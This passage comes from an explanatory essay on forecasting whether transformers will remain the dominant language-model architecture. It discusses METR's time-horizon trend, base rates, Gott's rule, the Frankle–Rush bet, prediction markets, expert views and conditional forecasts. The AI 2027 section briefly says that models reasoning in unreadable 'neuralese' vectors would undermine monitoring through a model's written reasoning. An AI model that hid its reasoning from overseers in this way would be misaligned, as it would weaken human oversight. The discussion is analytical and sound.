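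The likely reason is that a good or bad year tends to be followed by another of the same kind. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for this tendency, and with a value of 0.63 the predicted errors matched the real ones well at almost every horizon. For a forecast ten years ahead based on nine past changes, the parameter raises the figure of 21.1 to about 37 and widens the typical error for solar modules from a factor of 2 to a factor of 2.5.

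However, they chose 0.63 because it matched the errors. Their direct estimate from the cost series was 0.25, which fits the errors poorly, though they say that such short series give unreliable estimates. So the wider bands describe past errors well, but nobody had tested them on technologies outside the sample.

The sample also makes trends look more dependable than they are. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, because their costs had not clearly fallen over the full record. That makes sense in a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster couldn't have known at the time which ones to drop. Beyond about 11 years, the remaining 53 progressed slightly more slowly than forecast on average, while the six energy technologies progressed faster than forecast, so there is no standard correction to apply.

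### Seventeen doublings or thirty

The best-known trend in AI capability comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the measure. METR records how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve to each AI system's success rate as the tasks get longer for humans, and finds the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. METR calls this length the 50% time horizon, which is unrelated to the horizon of a forecast. A time horizon of two hours refers to how long the tasks take people, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster.

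The length of tasks that AI systems can complete has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, but the rate depends on the years one picks. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

Over ten years, a seven-month doubling time gives about 17 doublings, which multiplies task length by about 145,000. A four-month doubling time gives 30 doublings, a factor of about a billion. The two forecasts differ by a factor of more than 7,000, although both come from the same series.

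Neither result can be taken literally. Starting from a 12-hour task, 17 doublings give a task that would take one person about 870 years of full-time work, and 30 give one that would take more than six million years. Nobody can time a person on such tasks, so the measure has to become unusable long before 2036.

METR's time-horizon measure was already close to becoming unusable in 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concluded in November that the capabilities relevant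 to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

A small change in the pace of progress can affect a forecast within months, as Cotra's own experience shows. In January 2026 she expected the longest measured task length to reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, but she had raised her estimate in case progress had sped up. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was measured at 12 hours, and by March she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

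Over ten years, errors in measured task lengths matter less than errors in their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. A systematic error in the human times could shift the lengths by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. At a four-month doubling time, a factor of 2.3 is about five months of progress. Yet even lengthening the doubling time by 10 per cent, from 4 months to 4.4, removes nearly three doublings from the decade and cuts the task length forecast for the end of it by a factor of more than six.

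Doublings of the time horizon may also represent unequal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Someone who counts doublings within the 2-to-30-minute range could think progress has sped up when the tasks are merely similar in difficulty.

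Farmer and Lafond's results suggest how wide the error bands might be. In their data, technologies that improved faster also had larger yearly shocks. If the same relation held for a seven-month doubling time, a ten-year forecast based on seven yearly changes would be 17 doublings, with a standard deviation of about 6.6. This is a rough guide at best, since they studied costs rather than task length, and none of their technologies improved this fast.

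### Reasons for the rate to change

METR fits an exponential because it matched the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (which rises to infinity at a finite date). METR rejects a logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off, because it has seen no slowing. There is good reason not to fit a logistic curve to data from only its early part, since tiny differences in the data would produce very different ceilings. For the same reason, we also can't use the data to estimate how high a ceiling would be or when growth would slow.

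METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some evidence of acceleration. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. These scores come from a different index, so the 1.9 doesn't convert into a new doubling time for task length. Outsiders can't fully check the attribution to AI because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

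Other critics accept that AI is improving but doubt that the task lengths METR reports apply to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do on real research tasks, which are messier than benchmark tasks. METR also warns that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports part of the critics' argument. In October 2026 the company's agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight hours. Months earlier, Opus 4.6 had reached a 50 per cent success rate on METR tasks of about 12 hours. But OpenAI's two figures had been 23 and 13 per cent in March, so success on real tasks was also rising quickly.

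### Why a capability trend can't identify an architecture

METR's trend line uses only each model's release date and the task length it reached. If half the models on the chart had been recurrent networks with the same dates and results, the line and the forecast would be the same. Farmer and Lafond's method can apply one formula to both transistors and beer because it also uses no direct information about how a technology works.

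In the early 2010s Intel replaced the flat transistor with one whose channel stands up like a fin, and the number of transistors on a chip kept growing. Someone who extended the trend from 2005 could have forecast the 2015 count fairly well without knowing that the design would change, but the forecast would not have helped them predict the new design.

A continuing trend in task length doesn't by itself imply that transformers will be replaced. Another 17 doublings are as compatible with full attention as with a design nobody has thought of. A forecaster who has separate evidence that transformers can't reach certain task lengths can infer that a continuing trend requires a replacement, and can use the trend to estimate the date.

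Forecasters can extrapolate the use of an architecture directly, for example from the rising share of hybrids in Tan and colleagues' selection of releases. But that share had reached 63 per cent by 2026 and can't pass 100, so its growth has to slow, and developers can reverse course, as MiniMax did. Extrapolation also works only for a category that somebody already counts, so it can't reveal what might replace hybrids.

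### Counting changes of dominant architecture

Base rates can help estimate the chance that a new architecture will replace the dominant one, but forecasters must first define what counts as a replacement. Suppose it counts when a new broad family of designs produces most of the best published results at predicting text. By that definition, language modelling has had two replacements. Until about 2010 the best models were mostly n-gram models, which predict the next word from how often short sequences of words occur in a large collection of text. Recurrent networks overtook them in the early 2010s, and transformers overtook recurrent networks around 2018 or 2019. These dates are approximate, partly because many of the best systems combined n-gram models with neural networks for years.

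Small alterations to the rule or the period move the answer a long way:

| What counts as a change | Period | Changes | Rate per decade | Chance of none in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new broad family | 1986–2026 | 2 | 0.5 | 61% |
| A new broad family | 2006–2026 | 2 | 1 | 37% |
| The same, with LSTMs separate from simpler recurrent networks | 2006–2026 | 3 | 1.5 | 22% |
| The same, with the move away from full attention in every layer | 2006–2026 | 4 | 2 | 14% |

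The 1986 and 2006 rows for broad families count the same two events. Starting in 2006 leaves out twenty years in which n-gram models remained dominant, which alone lowers the chance of no change from 61 to 37 per cent. The last row depends on a reading of "replaced" in which only full attention over the whole text counts as attention.

The final column assumes a constant replacement rate. At one change per decade, the chance of a change in any one year is about 10 per cent, so the chance of ten years without one is about 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. Using ever shorter periods instead of years brings this figure to e⁻¹, or 37 per cent. In general, the chance of no change is e^(−rt), where r is the rate and t is the time. At one change per two decades, the chance of a decade without one is e^(−0.5), or 61 per cent.

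Two events are too few to estimate a rate precisely. If changes happen at random at a constant rate, a standard 95 per cent interval for two changes in 20 years runs from 0.12 to 3.6 per decade, which puts the chance of no change in the next ten years anywhere from 89 per cent down to 3 per cent. These ranges reflect only chance variation in the number of events, and disagreement about what counts as a change would add more uncertainty.

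The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. Few people worked on language models in 1990. By 2026, companies were spending billions of dollars on them, and AI agents could try thousands of small designs. Both changes could make replacements more frequent. But chips and software designed around transformers make them harder to replace. We can't tell from the past rate which effect is stronger.

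### Gott's rule

In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to estimate how much longer something will last from its age alone. He assumed that an observer sees it at a random moment in its lifetime, so the fraction of its life already over is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If its age is a years, it will last at least t more years when that fraction is no more than a/(a + t). The chance that it lasts at least t more years is therefore a/(a + t).

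The transformer was about 9.5 years old at the end of 2026, which gives it a 9.5/19.5, or 49 per cent, chance of lasting ten more years. The same reasoning gives a very wide 95 per cent range for its remaining life, from about three months to 370 years.

That 49 per cent lies between the 37 and 61 per cent of the constant-rate calculation because, under Gott's rule, the yearly chance of replacement is about one divided by the design's current age. Over the decade, that chance falls from about 1 in 9.5 to 1 in 19.5, close to the two rates behind the 37 and the 61. The agreement comes from the transformer's age, so it isn't independent support for any of the three figures.

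The rule's result also depends on what we measure the age of. If we count from 2019, when transformers had become dominant, the age is about 7.5 years and the chance of lasting ten more years is 43 per cent. The three-to-one hybrid that Qwen3-Next introduced to Alibaba's models in September 2025 is 1.25 years old, so its chance is only 11 per cent.

The weak point of Gott's rule is its assumption that the forecaster is observing a design at a random moment in its life. People ask how long the transformer will last partly because rival designs have appeared, and that isn't a typical moment. The rule also ignores everything the forecaster knows besides age. Applied to a person aged 90, it gives a 90 per cent chance of living to 100, far higher than mortality tables show. The rule is reasonable only when age is nearly all the information available, and much more is known about transformers.

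### The choice of reference class

Every base rate needs a reference class, the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as similar. Language modelling is an obvious class for the transformer, but speech and image recognition are also plausible. In speech recognition, hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states, dominated for roughly three decades before neural networks displaced them. In image recognition, convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters, dominated for less than ten years before transformers became serious rivals. Forecasters can therefore find a field to cite whether they expect the transformer to last or to be replaced. Pooling all three fields adds a few cases, but they are not independent, because the same advances in chips and training affected all three fields.

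There is no neutral way to choose a reference class. A narrow class contains cases that closely resemble the present one, but too few to give a stable rate. A broad class, such as dominant designs in all of engineering, has plenty of cases, but it includes ones like the petrol engine, which has powered most cars for over a century and, unlike an AI architecture, could not be replaced by releasing a new file.

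A sensible count of past changes can still produce a bad forecast, as language modelling shows. A forecaster in 2006 would have found no change of dominant architecture in the previous twenty years, and might have put the rate of change near zero. N-gram models were then about 30 years old, so Gott's rule would have given them a 75 per cent chance of lasting until 2016. Recurrent networks overtook them within about seven years, and transformers overtook recurrent networks a few years after that.

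## Expert opinion, bets and markets on the transformer's successor

Counts of past replacements leave out what specialists know about the designs now competing with the transformer. Two researchers have a public bet on whether the transformer will be replaced, due on 1 January 2027, and more than a hundred people have forecast the result on prediction sites. Other researchers have said in interviews what they expect, usually without giving odds.

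### The bet between Frankle and Rush

Jonathan Frankle, who was chief scientist of the AI company MosaicML, bet that a "Transformer-like model" will still hold the state of the art in most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027. Sasha Rush, of Cornell Tech and the AI company Hugging Face, took the other side of the bet.

Potts asked Rush about the bet in an October 2022 podcast episode (Potts, 2022). Rush had become interested in S4, a state-space model that was doing well on some tests and worked very differently from a transformer. He had also written a talk on how transformers had changed in five years, and concluded that nothing important was different. Code from 2017 was still roughly current, and he wondered whether the next five years would go the same way.

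Rush told Potts, "I think I'm going to lose this bet." Training a very large model means planning years ahead, so he guessed that companies would avoid major changes even if a better design existed. He expected chip makers to then build the transformer into their hardware, making alternatives even harder to explore, which is an example of Hooker's hardware lottery. Rush had taken his side of the bet because he was optimistic about science and wanted to believe that someone with a small budget, such as Albert Gu, who worked on S4, could come up with something radically new.

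Frankle argued from history in Latent Space's *MPT-7B and The Beginning of Context=Infinity*, a podcast from May 2023. He said that convolutional networks were still in use, that recurrent networks had lasted for decades, and that fundamental improvements were "really hard to come by". This history is weaker evidence than it seems, because a design can stay in use long after others outperform it, and the bet is about which design performs best. His team's experience is better evidence. They had reimplemented many promising papers and found that the gains often disappeared, much as Fedus and colleagues did.

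Frankle also distrusted fashion, with some reason, since the favoured challenger kept changing. Rush's favourite in 2022 was S4, the podcast's hosts asked Frankle about Hungry Hungry Hippos, and later in 2023 Latent Space's *RWKV* named a revived recurrent network as the year's most significant challenger. When a host asked what would replace the transformer if he lost the bet, Frankle said, "If I knew that I'd be working on it." His answer fits Popper's argument that we cannot predict knowledge we do not yet have. According to Tubegraph's summary of a later interview, Frankle was still confident of winning.

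Frankle and Rush never seem to have settled what "Transformer-like" means. Frankle's colleague Abhinav Venigalla pointed out on the podcast that a lot depended on "what counts as attention". Frankle replied that Rush had better be generous, and that even a plain fully connected network is a transformer with very simple attention, a definition under which Frankle could hardly lose. Rush told Potts he would have to ask Frankle whether a diffusion model made mostly of transformer blocks counted. A trader who asked Rush about mixture-of-experts models reports on the page for Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* that they count if the experts are transformers.

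Hybrids are now the most important case, since they make up nearly half of the leading open models in Tan and colleagues' sample. Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, write that hybrids can beat pure transformers at predicting text and on later tests. If a hybrid leads on 1 January, Rush could claim to have won the bet because the model has recurrent layers, and Frankle could claim the same because it uses attention.

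### The odds on two forecasting sites

On Metaculus, people submit probabilities and the site combines them. On Manifold, they trade shares for play money. A "yes" share pays one unit if the event happens, so a price of 0.64 corresponds to a probability of 64 per cent. will_aldred and elifland, in *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks*, put the question to Metaculus in May 2024. Saved copies of the two sites' pages give this record:

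| Date | Metaculus | Manifold |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 72% (13 forecasters) | |
| August 2025 | 92% | 56% (126 traders) |
| September 2025 | 90% (16 forecasters) | |
| November 2025 | 98% (19 forecasters) | |
| April 2026 | | 64% (129 traders) |

In August 2025 the sites were 36 points apart on what looks like the same question.

Differences of a few percentage points on Metaculus mean little. In 2020 Matthew_Barnett asked, in *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art*, whether such architectures would still lead language modelling in December 2025. In November 2025, Metaculus showed 94 per cent for his question and 98 per cent for the one that falls due 13 months later. Transformers can't be more likely to lead at the later date than at the earlier one unless a displaced design is likely to regain the lead. The inconsistency probably arose because the two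 questions had different wording and different forecasters (66 and 19 of them).

Extending these odds to ten years gives implausible results. If the yearly chance of replacement stayed constant, the 72 per cent of October 2024 would give the transformer a 22 per cent chance of lasting a decade, and the 98 per cent of November 2025 would give it 83 per cent. The outlook for the 2030s can't have changed that much in 13 months. More likely, forecasters raised their odds because the deadline was getting closer with no successor in sight. The rise is therefore useful evidence about the next year, but much less useful about 2036.

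### Explanations for the gap

Play money may not be the explanation, even though Manifold's traders lose nothing of value when they are wrong. Metaculus forecasters don't stake money either, and play-money prices can still approach certainty. In December 2025 the price in a similar Manifold market, *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, stood at 97 per cent.

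A shortage of traders doesn't explain the gap either. The bet's market had 129 traders, while the market that reached 97 per cent had 70. But the bet's market seems to have become less active. Only three traders joined it between August 2025 and April 2026, so its price may partly reflect old opinions.

Time discounting is a more promising explanation. Someone who buys a "yes" share in April 2026 can't use that money until January unless they sell early, so they may refuse to pay the full value even if they are sure of winning. The similar market fits this, because its price was only 68 per cent in Manifold's copy from December 2024, about a year before the end. But the discount would have to be very large, since a trader who bought at 64 and won would gain 56 per cent in less than nine months.

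Another market provides some evidence against discounting. In April 2026, traders in Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* put the chance of a loss at 15 per cent. Betting on the transformer there cost about 85, although the money would be tied up for a year longer than in the bet's market. Impatient traders should have paid less, not more. (This market had only six traders, so its price is weak evidence.)

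Under its rules, hybrids with transformer components don't count as a loss of dominance, which suggests a different explanation. In the bet's market, a trader asked about Jamba, a hybrid of attention and Mamba layers, and only another trader answered. Doubt about whether hybrids count as transformers could explain the whole gap. Suppose everyone agrees that the leader has a 58 per cent chance of being an ordinary transformer, a 40 per cent chance of being a hybrid, and a 2 per cent chance of being something else. People who are sure that hybrids count would say 98 per cent. People who think there is only a 15 per cent chance that the bettors will count a hybrid would say 58 + 0.15 × 40, or 64 per cent. These inputs are invented to match the two prices, so they show only that the explanation is possible.

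In Manifold's market *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027*, traders bet on whether that model will use a "transformer-like" architecture. The definition explicitly allows recurrent layers alongside attention, yet the market's ten traders put the probability at only 63 per cent in September 2025. The market's creator will personally choose the best model and wait for details of its architecture before paying out. That could take years if the model is closed, so discounting for the delay may lower this price more than others.

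Discounting for delay and doubt about hybrids could each still explain these prices. Prices from the last days of December 2026 could help distinguish them, because the discount should nearly vanish when there is almost no wait left, while doubt about what counts as a transformer would remain.

### How other markets classify a hybrid

Two other Manifold markets use stricter rules. *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* is about artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do intellectually. *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* is about the end of 2026. The table applies each set of rules to two hybrids, one with three linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer and the other with three Mamba layers in place of the linear-attention layers.

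| Question | Linear-attention hybrid | Mamba hybrid | Chance of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankle and Rush's bet | Undecided | Undecided | 64%, April 2026 |
| Transformers still leading by 2026? | Transformer, if recognisable as one | Transformer, if recognisable as one | 97%, December 2025 |
| Transformers no longer dominant before 2028? | Transformer | Transformer | 15%, April 2026 |
| Best multimodal model of 2027 transformer-like? | Transformer-like | Transformer-like | 63%, September 2025 |
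| First AGI a transformer? | Transformer | Not a transformer | 51%, February 2026 |
| Significant architectural advance by end of 2026? | New, if a "significant fusion" | New, if a "significant fusion" | 28%, May 2026 |

The AGI market's rules treat the two hybrids differently because they count linear attention as attention but don't count Mamba. A hybrid qualifies only if attention accounts for more than half of the parameters used to pass information between tokens. But linear attention and Mamba-2 use nearly the same formula, so two almost identical models could get opposite verdicts depending on which research tradition their designers came from. If public information doesn't make the classification clear, it depends on the developer's own description, which could be shaped by marketing.

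The market on a significant advance has stricter criteria. Besides having a new architecture, the model must be much better than earlier ones in some important respect and about as good at most other tasks. The price fell from 39 per cent in Manifold's copy from September 2025 to 28 per cent in May 2026. Traders still disagreed about how to apply these longer rules. An automated trader estimated the probability at 75 per cent and bought "yes" shares, reasoning that a state-space model called Mamba-3 appeared to meet every criterion. Another trader told it to check the criteria again.

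A question on the real-money site Polymarket avoids most of this. According to Accrue's *Will a dLLM be the top AI model before 2027?*, people bet on whether a diffusion language model will top the Chatbot Arena leaderboard at any point before the end of 2026. Whether a model counts depends on its developer's official documents, and the rules specify a substitute in case the leaderboard becomes unavailable. The question is still flawed, because a single day at the top would be enough for a yes, and a diffusion model whose developer kept its method secret wouldn't count.

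In May 2026, Polymarket Explorer listed the chance at 9 per cent for the real-money market *Will a dLLM be the top AI model before 2027?*, while Orrery listed it at 5 per cent. People had traded only about $3,000, so one small trade could account for the difference, and the use of real money hasn't made the price much more informative.

### What prominent researchers expect

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has told students that he expects a successor to the transformer. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes him as betting that there is another architecture to find that would be "as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs". Altman gave no date in that remark, so failure to find one by any particular year would not prove him wrong.

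Dubach thinks Altman is probably right, because several papers have proved that some of the transformer's worst properties are mathematical limits and not engineering problems. One of these proofs concerns the computation attention requires, which grows with the square of the text's length. This is good evidence that nobody will make exact attention need much less computation for very long texts. Developers could still keep attention, either by accepting the extra computation or by building hybrids.

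Yann LeCun, who developed convolutional networks, said at Davos in January 2025 that the current type of language model would last another three to five years, after which nobody sensible would use one as the central part of an AI system. That puts the change between 2028 and 2030. He wants models that predict an abstract representation of what comes next in the world, instead of the next word or pixel.

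But LeCun's approach mainly changes what a model learns to predict. I-JEPA, an image model that he and colleagues at Meta published in 2023, follows this approach and is built from transformers. So LeCun could be right about the end of today's language models while the transformer remains the dominant architecture.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the field was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research. He thought it would take five to twenty years to build a system that learns as well as a person. He complained that models generalise much worse than people, but didn't name a design that would fix this. Either a new architecture or a new way of training transformers would satisfy him.

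Others see plenty of room for progress without a successor. Łukasz Kaiser, a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper who works at OpenAI, told the investor Matt Turck in November 2025 that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were a new paradigm still early in its growth. These models owe their gains mostly to training. One Manifold trader sold out of a bet against the transformer because they expected researchers to mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead.

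Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, came closest to a ten-year forecast in an interview with Patel in October 2025. He noted that ten years earlier, before the transformer, researchers were already training large neural networks by gradient descent (repeatedly adjusting the parameters to reduce the error). He expected them to still be doing so in another ten years, with much bigger networks that might look somewhat different. Replacing the transformer would not make this forecast wrong, because it is about the training method, which has lasted through several architectures.

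### AI 2027 and reasoning without words

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, contains an unusually specific forecast about architecture. In March 2027 of the scenario, a fictional company's models start to reason in internal vectors, called "neuralese", instead of text.

A model that reasons in text must compress each step into one token. If it chooses from 100,000 tokens, each choice carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits. The vector inside the model holds thousands of numbers, so feeding that vector back into the early layers could pass on over a thousand times as much information. But this method makes training slow, as it did with older recurrent networks. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought this was why leading companies hadn't yet adopted it, and expected the benefits to outweigh this drawback by about April 2027. They also thought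 another development might have a similar effect, such as models learning to think in an artificial language that people can't read.

In November 2025 Kokotajlo said that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario, and gave "around 2030" as his expected date for AGI. He was revising the overall pace, not specifically the forecast about neuralese, which isn't due until spring 2027. Outsiders may not be able to check that forecast even then, because a company could adopt neuralese without announcing it. Neuralese would have large consequences for anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning, but a model that used it would probably still have attention in its layers. Frankle would therefore still have a good claim to have won his bet, even if the forecast came true in full.

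### Surveys of researchers

For its 2025 report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, most of them academics. Seventy-six per cent said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about whether scaling is enough, but people often cite the figure as if three-quarters of the field expected the transformer to be replaced. Someone could answer "very unlikely" because they think models need better memory or a different kind of training, and still expect models to use attention layers in 2036. The respondents also chose to take part, so they may not represent the field.

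Expert surveys have a poor recent record on the speed of AI progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave an 8.6 per cent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, who had an excellent record on earlier questions, gave 2.3 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. This miss is a reason to doubt experts who say that current methods can't reach some level of capability, though it doesn't discredit every expert answer. It also doesn't show whether experts misjudge changes of architecture, because a system of any design could have met the standard.

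### Who gains from the forecast

Several of the people who predict a post-transformer era have a financial interest in one. The company Pathway promotes its own design, Dragon Hatchling, as the transformer's successor. LeCun left Meta to found a company that builds the kind of model he had been recommending. The start-up Etched has the opposite interest, because it has designed a chip specifically for transformers that would lose most of its value if another architecture took over.

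The forecasts may still be right. LeCun held his view for years before he had a company to fund, and people naturally start companies to build what they believe in. But Pathway would predict the end of the transformer whether the chance was 90 per cent or 10, so its prediction should hardly change anyone's estimate. Independent tests of its design at large scale would be much better evidence.

Rush's position was more informative because it went against the interest of his employer, Hugging Face. As Potts pointed out to him, the company was best known for promoting the architecture he was betting against. His admission that he expected to lose is even more informative, because it went against his own side of the bet.

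Spending is also hard to interpret. In June 2026 OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, another co-author of the transformer paper, to lead its research on architecture. The hire shows that OpenAI considers this research worth a lot of money, but a better architecture would be so valuable that it could justify the search even if the chance of finding one were small.

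## Conditional forecasts, scenarios and directional forecasts

A forecaster who can't reliably estimate the probability that something will replace the transformer can still make a narrower claim. A conditional forecast covers only what happens if some condition holds. A scenario describes one course that events could take, and a directional forecast is only about whether a quantity will rise or fall. These forms require less knowledge than an outright prediction, and they commit the forecaster to less than readers tend to assume.

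### Conditional forecasts

The probability of an event E given a condition C is the chance that both happen, divided by the chance of C:

P(E given C) = P(E and C) / P(C)

The forecaster looks only at the futures in which C holds and asks in what share of them E happens too.

As an invented example, let E be that attention falls to a minority of the layers in leading language models by 2036, and let C be that the cost of memory becomes the main limit on running them. The forecaster gives C a 40 per cent chance. If C holds, E has a 50 per cent chance, and otherwise 15 per cent. The overall probability is

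P(E) = 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.20 + 0.09 = 0.29.

Splitting the 29 per cent this way helps people find where they disagree. Someone who accepts both conditional probabilities but gives C an 80 per cent chance would forecast 43 per cent. That person and the original forecaster could make progress by studying memory prices, without arguing about attention. The same figures also show that if attention falls to a minority of layers, the chance that memory was the main limit is 0.20/0.29, or 69 per cent.

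A forecaster who publishes only the 50 per cent probability, which applies if memory becomes the main limit, has made no claim about whether it will. If it doesn't, the forecast is void, so a forecaster who always picks unlikely conditions will hardly ever be wrong. Also publishing a forecast for the case where the condition isn't met prevents this, because one of the two always applies.

Conditional forecasts also fail when nobody can tell whether the condition held. A condition such as "if memory becomes the main limit" needs a test, such as memory making up more than half the price of an AI server according to a named industry report. A forecast is also of little use if its condition already contains the outcome. "If linear attention proves better in production, developers will adopt it" can hardly be wrong, because adoption would be the main evidence that linear attention was better.

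### Learning that a condition holds and bringing it about

P(E given C) is the probability of E if we learn that C holds. Someone deciding whether to bring C about needs the probability of E if they do so, which Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, writes as P(E given do(C)). The two can differ. People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56 per cent as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also thinner, richer and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D lowers the risk of death only slightly, if at all.

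The memory example can go wrong in the same way. Suppose that in three-quarters of the futures where memory becomes the main limit, it does so because people give models much longer texts, and attention then has a 60 per cent chance of falling to a minority of layers. In the other quarter, memory chips are scarce and the chance is only 20 per cent. The weighted average is the forecast of 50 per cent. A government that taxed memory heavily would make it the main limit without lengthening anyone's texts, so it should expect a chance nearer to 20 per cent.

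This matters most for conditional markets, in which people trade on what will happen if someone makes a certain decision. The economist Robin Hanson has long proposed using their prices as advice. His example in *Conditional Markets* is whether moving troops would lead to war. One asset pays a dollar if the troops move and war follows, and another pays a dollar if the troops move. If the first costs 6 cents and the second 30 cents (invented prices), the implied chance of war given a move is 6/30, or 20 per cent. The decision-maker compares this with the chance of war if the troops stay.

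Dynomight objects that such prices also reflect what the decision would reveal about the person making it. If an American president sent the military to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine, traders would learn that he was in an aggressive mood and might do other dangerous things. They would be right to expect a higher risk of nuclear war, even if the no-fly zone itself added little to that risk.

Letting the market make the decision doesn't automatically fix this. In another of Dynomight's examples, coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B has a 59 per cent chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41 per cent chance of being one that always lands tails. Traders buy contracts on each coin that pay a dollar if it lands heads. The organiser flips the coin with the higher final price and refunds everyone who bought contracts on the other. Coin A is slightly more likely to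 land heads, but contracts on coin B are worth more. If B always lands heads, its buyers get a dollar per contract. If it always lands tails and other traders find out, its price falls, the organiser flips A, and B's buyers get their money back.

Bolton Bailey tried this in a real market and announced, a day before trading closed, which kind of coin B was. By Dynomight's account, traders had bid B far above A. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that prices in such cases are badly biased, but he attributes the bias to new information arriving after traders set the prices and before someone decides. He thinks organisers can avoid the bias by deciding immediately after traders set the prices and by letting people with inside information trade. If organisers don't know when they will decide, they can hold a market before each possible decision date and include waiting as one of the options.

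Hanson also suggests, in *Decision Selection Bias*, randomly rejecting about 5 per cent of the proposals that would otherwise have passed. This should give good estimates of what happens without a change, though he concedes that estimates of what happens with it could still be distorted. So he and Dynomight agree that a conditional price can mislead a decision-maker who takes it at face value, but they disagree about how easily organisers can prevent this. Dynomight still wants more of these markets, as long as people treat them with the same suspicion as any other correlation.

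Suppose traders expected other companies to drop attention if OpenAI released a flagship model without it. OpenAI would presumably release such a model only if it had done very well in testing, so the release would be evidence that the design works well. An investor who pushed OpenAI into releasing a mediocre model without attention shouldn't expect rivals to follow.

### Conditional trees

Forecasters can link several conditions in a tree that leads to one distant question. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute tried this with the question of whether AI will reduce the human population to below 5,000 before 2100. They interviewed 21 specialists and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability for the final question, then named earlier events that had at least a 10 per cent chance of happening and would change that probability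 a lot. Each then gave the probability again, supposing that each event had happened.

The team turned the answers into 75 questions with resolution rules. It did not ask whether one event would cause the next, so the trees show what people would learn if an event happened, but not what effects the event would have.

Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their view of the final question would change if it did or didn't happen. From these answers the team calculated each question's value of information, meaning how much its answer should be expected to change a forecaster's mind. A dramatic event scores badly if it is very unlikely. In the memory example, learning about C would move the estimate from 29 per cent up to 50 or down to 15, an average move of about 17 points. A condition with a 2 per cent chance that would raise the estimate to 90 would move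 it by only about 2.4 points on average. (The institute's own measure is more elaborate, but has the same property.)

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular ones. Questions due by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For questions due between 2050 and 2070 the ratio was eleven, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. All the scores were low in absolute terms. Knowing the answer to the best question from the trees would reduce the forecasters' uncertainty about extinction by about 6.3 per cent, compared with about 0.3 per cent for the best popular question.

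Some of this advantage was predictable, because the people who wrote the popular questions weren't trying to provide evidence about extinction. The forecasters also spent a minute or less on each judgement. Most importantly, the scores measure how much the forecasters expected to change their minds. The team planned to compare this with how much they actually do once questions start to resolve in 2030. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has opened four of the questions to the public, each paired with the final question.

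A tree about architectures might include the question of whether any of the ten leading open-weight models will have no attention layers by 2029. A yes would greatly change a forecast about 2036, but if a yes is very unlikely, forecasters should expect to learn more from asking whether the average share of attention layers will have halved by 2029.

### Scenarios from Kahn to Shell

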